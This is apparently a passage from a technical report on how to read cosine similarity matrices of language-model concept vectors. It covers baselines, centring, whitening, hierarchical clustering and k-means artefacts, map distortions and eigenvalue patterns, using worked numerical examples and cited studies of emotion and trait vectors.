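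Recent models have the same problem. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, measured the average cosine between unrelated questions in ten models. It ranged from 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and was above 0.90 in all five Qwen models. Two concepts with a cosine of 0.9 in one of these models could therefore be less alike than two unrelated questions.

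An extreme case comes from Mamba-130M, a small language model that carries a running state from one token to the next. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) compared the model's final states for ten sentences on topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets. The average cosine was 0.9999, so the heatmap was a single block of colour. But a matrix that looks uniform may still contain information. Another set of vectors from the same model also had an average cosine of 0.9999 on a test of sentence similarity, yet the ranking of its cosines correlated with human ratings at 0.32. The correlation was only 0.24 for a set with an average cosine of 0.9966. The paper's averages are hard to compare across tests, however, because it also reports an average of 0.45 for that second kind of vector on the ten sentences.

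Researchers also use "anisotropy" to mean that most of the variation lies along a few directions. This often occurs together with high cosines, but a round cloud of points far from zero has high cosines even though it varies equally in every direction. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) measured cosines by their average and the spread of variation by IsoScore, which is unaffected by shifts of the whole cloud. They then trained models further with a penalty on high cosines. In the last layer of Qwen3 8B, the average cosine fell by 0.69, while IsoScore stayed the same to three decimal places.

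Meyer and Buys also compared 30 languages in nine open models and found that the average cosine varies by language. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, languages with less training data tended to have more similar vectors (the rank correlation between average cosine and amount of training data was −0.95). For this reason alone, a concept matrix computed from Yoruba texts could look more uniform than one computed from English texts.

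### When rank measures beat cosine

Parupudi tested 19 measures on the 19 encoders, using seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels, and scored each measure by the rank correlation between its similarities and the labels. To predict when cosine would do badly, Parupudi computed the share of each encoder's total variance that lies in its most variable neuron. This share was below 1% in ten encoders and higher in the other nine. GPT-2 had the highest share, 41%, and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

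| | Ten encoders with evenly spread variance | Nine encoders with concentrated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for cosine | 0.602 | 0.324 |
| Average gain from the best alternative | 0.001 | 0.055 |

In the second group, rank correlation alone improved on cosine by 0.053, and Manhattan distance improved on it by 0.028. The variance share correlated with the best alternative's gain at 0.95 across all 19 encoders, and at 0.91 without GPT-2.

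Most models in the first group had been trained specifically to compare sentences by cosine. The second group consisted mainly of ordinary language models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which are closer to the models researchers study with concept matrices. However, a concept vector is usually an average over many texts, often with a mean subtracted. Parupudi tested single sentences and did not subtract a mean, so the gain for concept matrices could be smaller.

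Parupudi then removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each encoder. In the second group, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the best alternative shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. This is good evidence that a few directions cause most of the problem, although removing them also removes any useful information they contain. In the first group, removing the ten highest-variance directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014.

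### Subtracting a baseline

One way to make cosines comparable across models is to subtract what unrelated inputs would give. Park, Yoon and colleagues estimate the average cosine μ between random questions at each layer, then convert each cosine s to

(s − μ) / (1 − μ)

Unrelated inputs now score 0 on average, and identical ones still score 1. With a baseline of 0.2, the within-pair cosines in matrix A (the example with two blocks) change from 0.8 to 0.75, and the other cosines become 0.

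This changes the colours in a heatmap but not the order of the entries, because every entry goes through the same formula. In the example with the shifted vectors, the dog would still be closer to the truck than to the cat. The formula also magnifies small differences when μ is close to 1. When μ is 0.98, cosines of 0.985 and 0.99 become 0.25 and 0.5, so a gap of 0.005 becomes 0.25, whether it is real or noise. This is why Park, Yoon and colleagues plotted the original values when they compared layers.

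The baseline also depends on the inputs. Here it came from pairs of factual questions, which share a language and a format. Random pairs of poems and computer programs would probably give a lower baseline, and the same concepts would then appear more similar relative to it.

### What centring does to a matrix

Centring subtracts the mean of the listed vectors from each of them. In the shifted example, the mean is (10, 10), so subtracting it restores the original cosines of 0.8 and −0.95. Yao and colleagues note that centring can make cosines insensitive to any shift that all the vectors share.

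It also forces some of the entries to be negative. Suppose the n centred vectors v₁, …, vₙ all have length L, and let c̄ be the average cosine between different vectors. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

0 = ‖v₁ + … + vₙ‖² = nL² + n(n − 1)L²c̄

The first term comes from multiplying each vector by itself, and the second comes from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors. Dividing by nL² gives

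c̄ = −1 / (n − 1)

The average is therefore −0.33 for four concepts and about −0.006 for the 171 emotions in the Claude study. The average cosine can differ from these values if the centred vectors have different lengths. Some cosines must still be negative, because the inner products between different vectors add up to minus the sum of the squared lengths.

We can centre matrices A and B without knowing the vectors, as long as they all have length 1, because their cosines are then also their inner products. Centring subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole matrix. With the diagonal included, all of these means are 0.55 in both matrices, so every entry falls by 0.55. The diagonal entries become 0.45, and dividing every entry by 0.45 turns the results back into cosines.

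| | Original cosine | After subtracting 0.55 | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A, dog and cat | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Matrix A, dog and car | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.78 |
| Matrix B, any pair | 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.33 |

Matrix B is now a simplex pattern, in which all the concepts are equally and maximally far apart. Matrix A still has its two blocks, which now contrast more strongly with the other entries. But the cosine between dog and car has gone from 0.2 to −0.78, even though the network's representations haven't changed. The negative value means that dog and car are less alike than average for this list, not that the network represents them as opposites.

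A longer list can reverse the sign of a centred cosine. Suppose we add 16 concepts whose vectors are at right angles to these four and to one another. Dog and car are now more alike than most pairs on the list, and their centred cosine is about 0.05. Subtracting a mean computed from a large, separate collection of texts would avoid this dependence on the list.

Negative cosines are easier to interpret when each vector is the difference between two opposite poles. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed a vector for each of five personality traits by subtracting the average for texts low in the trait from the average for texts high in it. The vector for neuroticism had cosines between −0.41 and −0.55 with the other four. A negative cosine here means that moving towards high neuroticism also moves partly towards the low end of the other trait,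 regardless of which traits are on the list. The cause is uncertain, but the vectors may partly reflect how favourable the texts sound, because people usually see the high end of the other four traits as desirable.

### Standardising, whitening and removing directions

Centring does not remove the influence of oversized neurons whose values vary between concepts. *Standardising* also divides each neuron's values by their standard deviation, so that every neuron varies by the same amount. Timkey and van Schijndel used this method to correct cosine similarity, but it makes a neuron with only slight, random variation count as much as any other.

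*Whitening* equalises the variance in every direction, including directions that combine many neurons. If a researcher computes it from the concept vectors themselves, it usually destroys the pattern. Let X be the table of centred vectors, with one row for each of n concepts. In a layer with thousands of neurons, these rows normally span n − 1 dimensions, the most that n centred vectors can. Apart from a constant factor, the inner products after whitening are

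X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ = I − J/n

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for an inverse when a matrix has none, and J is a table of 1s. Each diagonal entry is 1 − 1/n and each other entry is −1/n, so every cosine is −1/(n − 1). Matrices A and B would both end up with −0.33 everywhere. This is the problem that Kornblith and colleagues found with measures that ignore all reversible linear transformations. Avoiding it requires estimating the variances from a separate sample with many more vectors than the layer has neurons.

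A milder option is to remove only the few directions with the most variance, as Parupudi did. The effect depends on the data used to find those directions. In the emotion vectors from Claude and Gemma, the direction of greatest variance mostly follows how pleasant the emotions are, so removing it would erase the clearest pattern in the matrix. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this by finding the directions in neutral dialogues instead.

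Removing shared components can also make the vectors less useful. When Bhandari and colleagues made all five trait vectors orthogonal, adding them to a model's activations changed its behaviour much less, so they separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Meyer and Buys list studies in which training models to have more evenly spread vectors improved performance, and others in which it had no effect or made performance worse.

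### A shared axis in 24 fine-tuned models

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied a case where a shared component affected the whole matrix. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait, such as honesty, power-seeking or caring about the user. They ran 50 neutral prompts through each copy and the original. Each trait's direction was the average change in layer 31 activations from the original to the fine-tuned copy.

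All 276 cosines between these directions were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. Even pairs of traits with opposite effects on behaviour had cosines in the middle of this range. The main reason was that every copy had moved along the same axis, which accounted for about 52% of each direction's length. The positive cosines are therefore not good evidence that the 24 traits were all related.

If each direction has exactly 52% of its length along the shared axis, that part contributes 0.52², or about 0.27, to every cosine. The lowest cosine is 0.09, so the remaining parts of the two directions in that pair must point partly away from each other. Two directions can therefore have a positive cosine in the full matrix even when the parts specific to each trait have a negative one.

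What the axis represents is less clear. The researchers describe it as a general effect of fine-tuning, but it could reflect something that all 24 training sets had in common, such as their question-and-answer format.

After removing the average direction, Hunter and colleagues compared random pairs of traits with pairs that should be opposite according to the models' behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. The expected opposites pointed away from each other no more than the random pairs did (p = 0.68). The comparison with random pairs was necessary because removing the average direction makes the vectors add up to zero, as centring does, so some negative cosines were bound to appear whatever the traits.

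The researchers had identified six groups of traits for which the models' test scores tended to rise and fall together. Only the empathy group also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Clustering the directions themselves gave five groups, which partly overlapped with the behavioural ones. The results were similar at layers 18 and 27, but each trait had only one training run, so random variation between runs could explain some of the mismatch.

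### When training leaves the scale free

The repairs so far assume that the network's scale for each dimension is meaningful. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that this is not always true by studying linear recommender systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predict the user's interest in the item from the inner product of the two vectors.

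Suppose a user has the vector (3, 1) and two films have the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). The predictions, which are the dot products of the user vector with each film vector, are 7 and 5, and the cosine between the films is 0.8. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, the user becomes (1, 1) and the films become (6, 1) and (3, 2). The predictions are still 7 and 5, but the cosine between the films is now 0.91.

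Whether training fixes the scale of each dimension depends on its *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages large weights. Steck and colleagues compared two common forms. The first penalises only the product ABᵀ, where A and B are the tables of weights that produce the user and film vectors. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, leaves that product unchanged, so every choice of D gives an equally good solution. When the model has as many dimensions as there are films, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different films exactly 0.

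The second form of regularisation penalises the user vectors and the film vectors separately. This determines the cosines uniquely but doesn't guarantee that they match what people mean by similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, the similarity matrix looked very different under each of three reasonable choices of D, and the second form produced a matrix that differed from all three.

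Steck and colleagues proved these results only for linear models, though they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. Yao and colleagues identify the same freedom in the attention mechanism of language models, which compares a "query" vector for one token with "key" vectors for others by taking inner products. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves these products unchanged, so the model computes the same function, but the cosines between keys can change. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys have less of this freedom, but still some.

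The rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, where most of the concept vectors in this report come from, so it gives no reason to distrust their cosines. One could also reply that a trained network's cosines are facts about that network, even if another version would give different ones. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone making a broader claim needs to show that the similarities are stable across training runs.

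### An alternative inner product

The vectors at a model's output can be changed with similar freedom. The score for a possible next token is the inner product of a context vector λ and the token's unembedding vector γ. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a transformation that replaces each γ with A(γ − γ₀) and each λ with A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A and fixed vector γ₀. All the scores for a given context change by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but the cosine between two unembedding vectors can change considerably.

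Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed using meaning to choose among these possibilities. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. A word's language and the sex of the person it refers to are an example, since "king" can change to the French "roi" without changing to "queen". In their poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, they define a *causal inner product* as one that is zero for every pair of causally separable concepts. Their estimate of it is

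⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening the vectors with Σ and then taking ordinary inner products. In a follow-up, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". They tested it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and related the hierarchy of the concepts to the geometry of their vectors.

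*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues, in reply, that the right angles in both papers appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. This is likely because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosines typically differ from zero by only about 0.016. Whitening can also create right angles by removing the correlations between dimensions. A near-zero entry is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to keep two concepts separate.

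Yao and colleagues take the dispute as a reason to state the inner product explicitly, because the question is then which inner product makes the concepts orthogonal, and why. The objection is also weaker for entries far from zero. If the directions for English-to-French and English-to-German had a large cosine after whitening with the whole vocabulary, random directions could not explain it, although overlap in the words used to compute them still might.

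## Ordering the rows and finding clusters

A similarity matrix has no natural row order, so researchers have to choose one before they draw the heatmap. Their choice determines whether any blocks are visible. Many also divide the concepts into clusters or plot them as points on a map. The usual methods produce clusters or a map even from data with no groups.

### The same matrix in a different order

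Here is matrix A, the four-concept example with two blocks, after cat and car have swapped places.

| | dog | car | cat | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **car** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **cat** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **truck** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Every pair has the same similarity as before, but the blocks have turned into a checkerboard. Of the 24 possible orders, eight keep the animals together and the vehicles together. With ten animals and ten vehicles, only about one order in 92,000 does. A scrambled heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks structure. RSA avoids the problem because it compares matrices pair by pair, so the order doesn't affect the result as long as both matrices use the same one.

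The simplest way to order the rows is by known category, for example with all the animals first and then all the vehicles. This order can only show groups that the researcher already had in mind. If the network groups concepts by size, ordering them by animals and vehicles could hide that grouping.

The rows can also be sorted by their values in an eigenvector, a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. The leading eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue. For matrix A in its original order, this is (1, 1, 1, 1), because every row adds up to 2.2. It can't order the four concepts because it gives them all the same value. The next eigenvector, (1, 1, −1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 1.4 and separates the animals from the vehicles. Centring the vectors reduces the first eigenvalue to zero, so the eigenvector that separates the two groups becomes the leading one.

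*Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering* (2018) describes a related method, which assumes that the items form a chain and that similarity falls with distance along it. Archaeologists, for example, can put graves in date order by counting the types of artefact the graves share. When the items are in the right order, the entries of their similarity matrix fall steadily away from the diagonal, which makes it a Robinson matrix. *Active Seriation* (2026) notes that only two orders produce this pattern, one the reverse of the other.

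Eigenvector ordering works better for graded concepts, such as words for temperature, than for separate groups. With three equally distant groups, one valid eigenvector gives the groups the values 1, 1 and −2. A little noise would then mix the rows of the two tied groups. *Improved Visual Saliency of Graph Clusters with Orderable Node-Link Layouts* (2024) cites a benchmark of many ordering methods, in which clustering-based methods worked best for spotting clusters.

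### Building a tree of clusters

The usual clustering method for ordering a heatmap is agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Each item starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020, *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*). The merges form a tree, called a dendrogram, and the order of its leaves gives the order of the rows.

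The algorithm also needs a rule, called a linkage, for the similarity between clusters with more than one member. Single linkage uses the most similar pair across the two clusters, complete linkage uses the least similar pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. On matrix A, all three give the same tree, because every animal has a similarity of 0.2 to every vehicle. They give different trees for this made-up matrix:

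| | owl | bat | mouse | duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **owl** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| **bat** | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **mouse** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **duck** | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1 |

Every linkage merges owl and bat first, at a similarity of 0.6. The table below gives the similarities for the next merge, with each linkage's choice in bold.

| Possible merge | Single | Average | Complete |
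|---|---|---|---|
| owl and bat, with mouse | **0.5** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| owl and bat, with duck | 0.45 | **0.35** | 0.25 |
| mouse with duck | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.3** |

If we stop at two clusters, single linkage leaves the duck on its own, average linkage leaves the mouse on its own, and complete linkage gives two pairs. Single linkage groups the owl with the mouse because the bat resembles both, even though the owl and the mouse have a similarity of 0.1. A long chain of such bridges can join very different concepts. *ConiVAT* (2020) describes the same weakness in VAT, a method related to single linkage that reorders a dissimilarity matrix so that clusters appear as dark blocks. Points that bridge clusters make these blocks much harder to see.

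Choosing a linkage still leaves many possible row orders, because the two branches at each merge can swap sides without changing the tree. A tree of n items allows 2ⁿ⁻¹ orders. The complete-linkage tree above allows both "owl, bat, mouse, duck" and "bat, owl, mouse, duck". The second puts the owl next to the mouse, the least similar pair in the matrix. Optimal leaf ordering picks the order with the highest total similarity between neighbouring rows, which here is the first.

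Sofroniew and colleagues ordered their matrix of 171 emotions by hierarchical clustering but did not say which linkage they used. Hollowell used average linkage for the Gemma matrix and treated the order only as a display choice.

### Blocks in random data

Clustering puts similar concepts next to each other, so it moves high entries towards the diagonal even when they are noise. Suppose the off-diagonal entries for 171 concepts are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each concept has 170 similarities to other concepts, and the highest will be about 0.27 on average. Clustering places many of these chance pairs side by side, which creates a bright fringe along the heatmap's diagonal. Small squares appear where several chance similarities fall among the same few concepts.

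These squares are easy to mistake for a discovery. The blog post *Random Interlude* (2018) clusters 40,000 independent random numbers, and the resulting heatmap seems to show distinct groups of genes.

Network researchers have measured a similar effect using *modularity*, the share of links within groups minus the share expected by chance. *Comparing community structure identification* reports that a random network with 128 nodes and 1,024 links can reach a modularity of 0.208. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* attributes this to the huge number of ways to divide a network, one of which is likely to fit the chance fluctuations well. Even ten concepts can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

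An ordinary significance test can't confirm clusters that were found in the same data. Gao and colleagues generated 100 random points, used average linkage to divide them into three clusters, and tested whether the cluster means differed. Across 2,000 such datasets, the test found significant differences far too often, because the algorithm forms clusters that differ from each other. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) calls this reuse of the data double dipping. Gao and colleagues' own test corrects for it by comparing the difference between clusters with its usual size among datasets that produce the same clusters.

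If researchers fix the order of the rows before they see the matrix, noise in the similarities cannot influence that order. A chance similarity between two concepts is then no more likely to fall inside an expected block than in any other set of cells of the same size.

Researchers can also find the row order on separate data. For the emotions, they could cluster a matrix from half of the stories and apply the resulting order to a matrix from the other half. Gao and colleagues warn that splitting the data fails when new items are assigned to clusters by their own values, because those values then help to define the groups. That problem does not arise here because the emotions are the same in both halves and keep their places in the order.

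Neuroscientists use similar checks when they sort neurons to reveal sequences of activity. In *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, an order computed from part of a recording in mice also revealed sequences in the rest. In *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum*, the researchers shifted each neuron's spike times at random and repeated the sorting. The order of the neurons' peaks in ten-second trials then no longer correlated with their order in five-second trials.

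Splitting the stories only removes noise that differs between the halves. If the emotion vectors pointed in random but fixed directions, both halves would give the same matrix, and a row order chosen from one half would produce the same false blocks in the other. Gemma's matrices barely change when Hollowell resamples the stories, so they would pass this check even if the clusters were meaningless. To rule out a chance arrangement, researchers need to test new concepts from the same categories or compare the results with a null model, for example with a permutation test.

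### K-means and the number of clusters

K-means puts each concept vector into exactly one of k clusters, where the researcher chooses k. It starts with k centres, often picked at random. It then assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

Dividing graded data into a fixed number of clusters, k, creates boundaries where there are no gaps. For example, suppose nine words for temperature are evenly spaced at positions 1 to 9. With k = 3, the best division is 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, although 3 is as close to 4 as to 2. With k = 2, two divisions are equally good: 1–4 and 5–9, or 1–5 and 6–9. The middle word's cluster then depends on the random start.

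One common way to choose k is the silhouette score, which Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, define for each item as

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If distance is 1 minus the cosine, each concept in matrix A has a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.75 for the animal and vehicle clusters. In matrix B, where all the similarities are equal, the same clusters score 0.

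Researchers often choose the k with the highest average score. But the score requires at least two clusters, so they can't use it to select "no clusters", and graded data can score quite well. The nine temperature words, for example, average 0.47 for three clusters and 0.54 for two.

Counting blocks by eye is no more reliable. *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) notes that viewers may disagree about the number of clusters when the blocks have unclear boundaries. Sofroniew and colleagues tried several values of k and reported the result for k = 10, which gave interpretable groups, such as one with joy and excitement and another with anger and hostility. So the ten clusters are a convenient summary but don't show that Claude has ten families of emotion.

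### How stable the emotion clusters are

Hollowell also used k = 10 and ran k-means on Gemma's emotion vectors with 50 random seeds. To compare the results, Hollowell used the *adjusted Rand index*, which counts pairs of concepts. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of pairs that each clustering puts together, n₁₂ the number that both put together, and N the number of all pairs. The index is

(n₁₂ − E) / (½(n₁ + n₂) − E), with E = n₁n₂ / N

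where E is the value of n₁₂ expected by chance. Identical clusterings score 1, and chance agreement scores 0 on average. For the two divisions of the nine temperature words into two clusters, n₁ and n₂ are both 16, n₁₂ is 12 and N is 36. The index is 0.55, even though only one word has moved.

The average index between Gemma's runs was 0.686, and the lowest was 0.467. Hollowell describes this as about a third of assignments changing between seeds, but the index counts pairs, so it does not translate directly into a share of words. The seeds change only the starting centres, so these figures don't include variation from using different stories or a different list of emotions.

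Gemma's runs had an average index of 0.660 against the clusters that Sofroniew and colleagues reported for Claude. This is almost as high as the agreement between two Gemma runs, so much of the apparent difference between the models could come from k-means. The single run that Hollowell reported in full had an index of only 0.547 against Claude's clusters. It was also less typical than most, with an average index of 0.622 against the other Gemma runs. Comparing only the published cluster lists would therefore make the two models look less similar than they are.

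The clusters for joy, anger and fear were the most stable across seeds and the closest matches to Claude's clusters. Hollowell measured each match by dividing the number of emotions in both clusters by the number in either, which gave 0.83 for joy, 0.68 for anger and 0.63 for fear. Other cluster boundaries differed between Claude and Gemma. For example, Claude's "Fear and Overwhelm" cluster covers emotions that fall into separate fear and astonishment clusters in Gemma.

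The emotions that changed clusters most often were "infatuated", "paranoid", "mortified", "embarrassed", "restless" and "bored". "Infatuated" is the extreme case. Its cosine with "aroused" is 0.548, but none of its others is above 0.28, and its weaker similarities are spread across warm, self-conscious and joyful emotions. K-means assigns every emotion to a cluster, so small changes elsewhere can move "infatuated" from one to another.

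Finding a concept's nearest neighbour doesn't require clustering. In Gemma, "joyful" is closest to "happy", with a cosine of 0.977, and "compassionate" is closest to "empathetic", at 0.965. Nearest neighbours don't change with the seed or row order, so Hollowell treats them as firmer evidence than the clusters. But every concept has a nearest neighbour, even if it is distant, so the list is only informative alongside the cosines.

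Hollowell also measured how compact each cluster was by counting how many of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours were in its own cluster. The average share was 0.756. It was 0.95 for the core of the anger cluster, 0.45 for astonishment and 0.28 for a cluster of four words about fatigue. Hollowell interprets the low scores as evidence of bridges between families, but the fatigue score is probably low because the cluster is small. A word in a four-word cluster can have at most three of its ten nearest neighbours there, so the highest possible score is 0.3. A score of 0.28 therefore means that the fatigue words are nearly all among one another's ten nearest neighbours.

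### Maps of graded data

Maps show the concepts without dividing them into clusters, but distort the distances between them. Classical multidimensional scaling turns the distances into a matrix of centred inner products and uses its leading eigenvectors as coordinates. Two dimensions are often too few. The four concepts in matrix B are all equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron, so any flat map puts some pairs closer together than others. For Gemma's emotion vectors, the best flat map keeps only about 40% of the variance.

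A single gradient can also look like a curve. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) applies multidimensional scaling to votes in the US House of Representatives and explains why the resulting map is shaped like a horseshoe. The shape appears when items have an underlying order but their similarities are informative only for close neighbours. All distant pairs then look about equally far apart, so the line bends, and a reader could mistake the bend for a second dimension.

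Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to keep near neighbours close together. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map cannot show how strongly the data are clustered. Adding the same amount to every squared distance, or multiplying all the distances by the same factor, leaves the possible maps unchanged. If we shrink the differences in matrix A a hundredfold, its similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.404 and 0.398. The resulting matrix is almost the same as matrix B, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from it as from matrix A. A heatmap would show the difference, unless its colour scale were stretched to fit the data.

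The proof covers only t-SNE, but UMAP has related problems. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, found that methods of this kind can pull overlapping groups apart and break a continuous cloud into small false clusters. In their t-SNE example, two overlapping clouds looked much more separate on the map than they were.

Repeating a projection with new seeds doesn't always expose false patterns. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP 1,000 times on random points from a single round cloud. The maps were almost identical, but they all showed dense and sparse patches that were not in the underlying distribution. They suggest adding a little noise to the data before each run, which makes such patches less stable.

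*Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) gives an idea of how much a UMAP map can lose. Its dataset covers 100 cities, roughly as many items as a typical concept matrix, and it compares the maps with the original data under 54 combinations of settings and seeds. After a correction, the overlap between a city's ten nearest neighbours on the map and in the data was between 0.52 and 0.60. Clusters computed from the maps had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.34 to 0.61 with clusters computed from the original data.

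UMAP also gives each concept a single position, even if it belongs in two neighbourhoods. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes splitting such items into several points. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) recommends avoiding the layout's distortions by analysing the nearest-neighbour network that UMAP builds before it draws the map.

### Overlapping dimensions instead of clusters

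Mahner and colleagues offer an alternative that lets a concept belong to several groups at once. Their method, Similarity-Based Representation Factorization (SRF), approximates a similarity matrix S as

S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has a row for each concept, a column for each dimension and no negative entries. Suppose the dimensions are "flies" and "small mammal", and the rows are (1, 0) for owl, (0.7, 0.7) for bat and (0, 1) for mouse. The approximation gives the bat a similarity of 0.7 to both the owl and the mouse, and gives the owl and the mouse a similarity of 0. A clustering would have to put the bat with one or the other.

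SRF chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some entries of the matrix and checking how well different numbers of dimensions predict them. The entries depend on one another, so if too few are hidden, the visible ones can nearly determine them and the test tends to select too many dimensions. Mahner and colleagues therefore hide a large share of the entries. In simulations, their method found the true number more accurately than two standard alternatives. On seven real datasets, from human judgements, brain recordings, word associations and an image model, it found between 2 and 268 dimensions.

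The method is less suited to strongly graded data. In the simulations, it recovered the dimensions less accurately as they became more diffuse and overlapping. Different random starts can give different solutions, so Mahner and colleagues run it 30 times and keep the most central solution. If the chosen number of dimensions is too high, the extra ones may fit noise and still look meaningful.

Emotion vectors are also difficult to use with SRF because it requires non-negative similarities, and many of their cosines are negative. For vectors with negative values, Mahner and colleagues instead calculate similarity from the distance d, as exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is 0.4 times the median distance. Two concepts at the median distance then have a similarity of only about 0.04, and more distant pairs are even closer to 0. Joy and sadness would look much like two unrelated emotions, so most of the contrast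 between pleasant and unpleasant, the strongest pattern in the original matrix, would be lost before the factorisation.

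## What diffuse, uniform, blocked and banded matrices mean

The pattern in a similarity matrix reflects how the concept vectors are arranged. For example, separate groups produce blocks, and a line or a ring produces bands. But some very different arrangements produce similar heatmaps. The matrix's eigenvalues help to tell these arrangements apart, and reordering the concepts doesn't change the eigenvalues.

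### What eigenvalues add

If all the concept vectors have length 1, each eigenvector of their cosine matrix corresponds to a direction in the network's space, and its entries are proportional to the concepts' positions along that direction. The eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of those positions. Because every vector has a squared length of 1, the eigenvalues for K concepts add up to K.

Matrix A, the four-concept example with blocks, and matrix B, the one without, both have a largest eigenvalue of 2.2, which reflects only what all four concepts share. The other three eigenvalues of B are all 0.6, so the concepts differ equally in every remaining direction. In A, the second eigenvalue is 1.4 and corresponds to the split between animals and vehicles. The last two are 0.2 each and correspond to the small differences between dog and cat and between car and truck.

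| Pattern | Example | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | Four concepts at right angles | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Uniform | Matrix B | 2.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Simplex | Four concepts with every cosine at −0.33 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 0 |
| Blocks | Matrix A | 2.2, 1.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Nested blocks | Four animals and four plants, in pairs | 3.6, 2, 0.8, 0.8, then 0.2 four times |
| Band | Freezing, cold, warm, hot | 2.54, 1.02, 0.26, 0.18 |
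| Ring | Twelve months on a circle | 6, 6, then 0 ten times |

In the nested example, the pairs are owl and duck, trout and cod, oak and pine, and daisy and poppy. The cosine is 0.8 within a pair, 0.5 between animals from different pairs or plants from different pairs, and 0.2 between an animal and a plant. In the temperature example, the cosine is 0.7 for neighbouring words, 0.4 for words two steps apart, and 0.1 for freezing and hot.

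The matrix for the four temperature words has fairly similar eigenvalues to matrix A, even though the temperature words are graded and the concepts in A form two groups. The second eigenvector shows this difference more clearly. For A it has two levels, (1, 1, −1, −1), while for the temperature words it decreases gradually, at about (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1).

### Entries near zero

Random directions in a space with many dimensions give entries near zero. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine typically differs from zero by about 1/√d. In Gemma 2 27B, where d = 4,608, that is 0.015. Among the 14,535 pairs that 171 random directions form, the largest cosine would be only about 0.06.

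This baseline assumes that the vectors could point anywhere. If most of their variation lies along a few directions, chance cosines are much larger. Gemma's emotion vectors effectively use about eight dimensions, and random vectors with the same spread would have cosines of around 1/√8, or 0.35. An entry of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable for these vectors, even though it would stand out against the original baseline.

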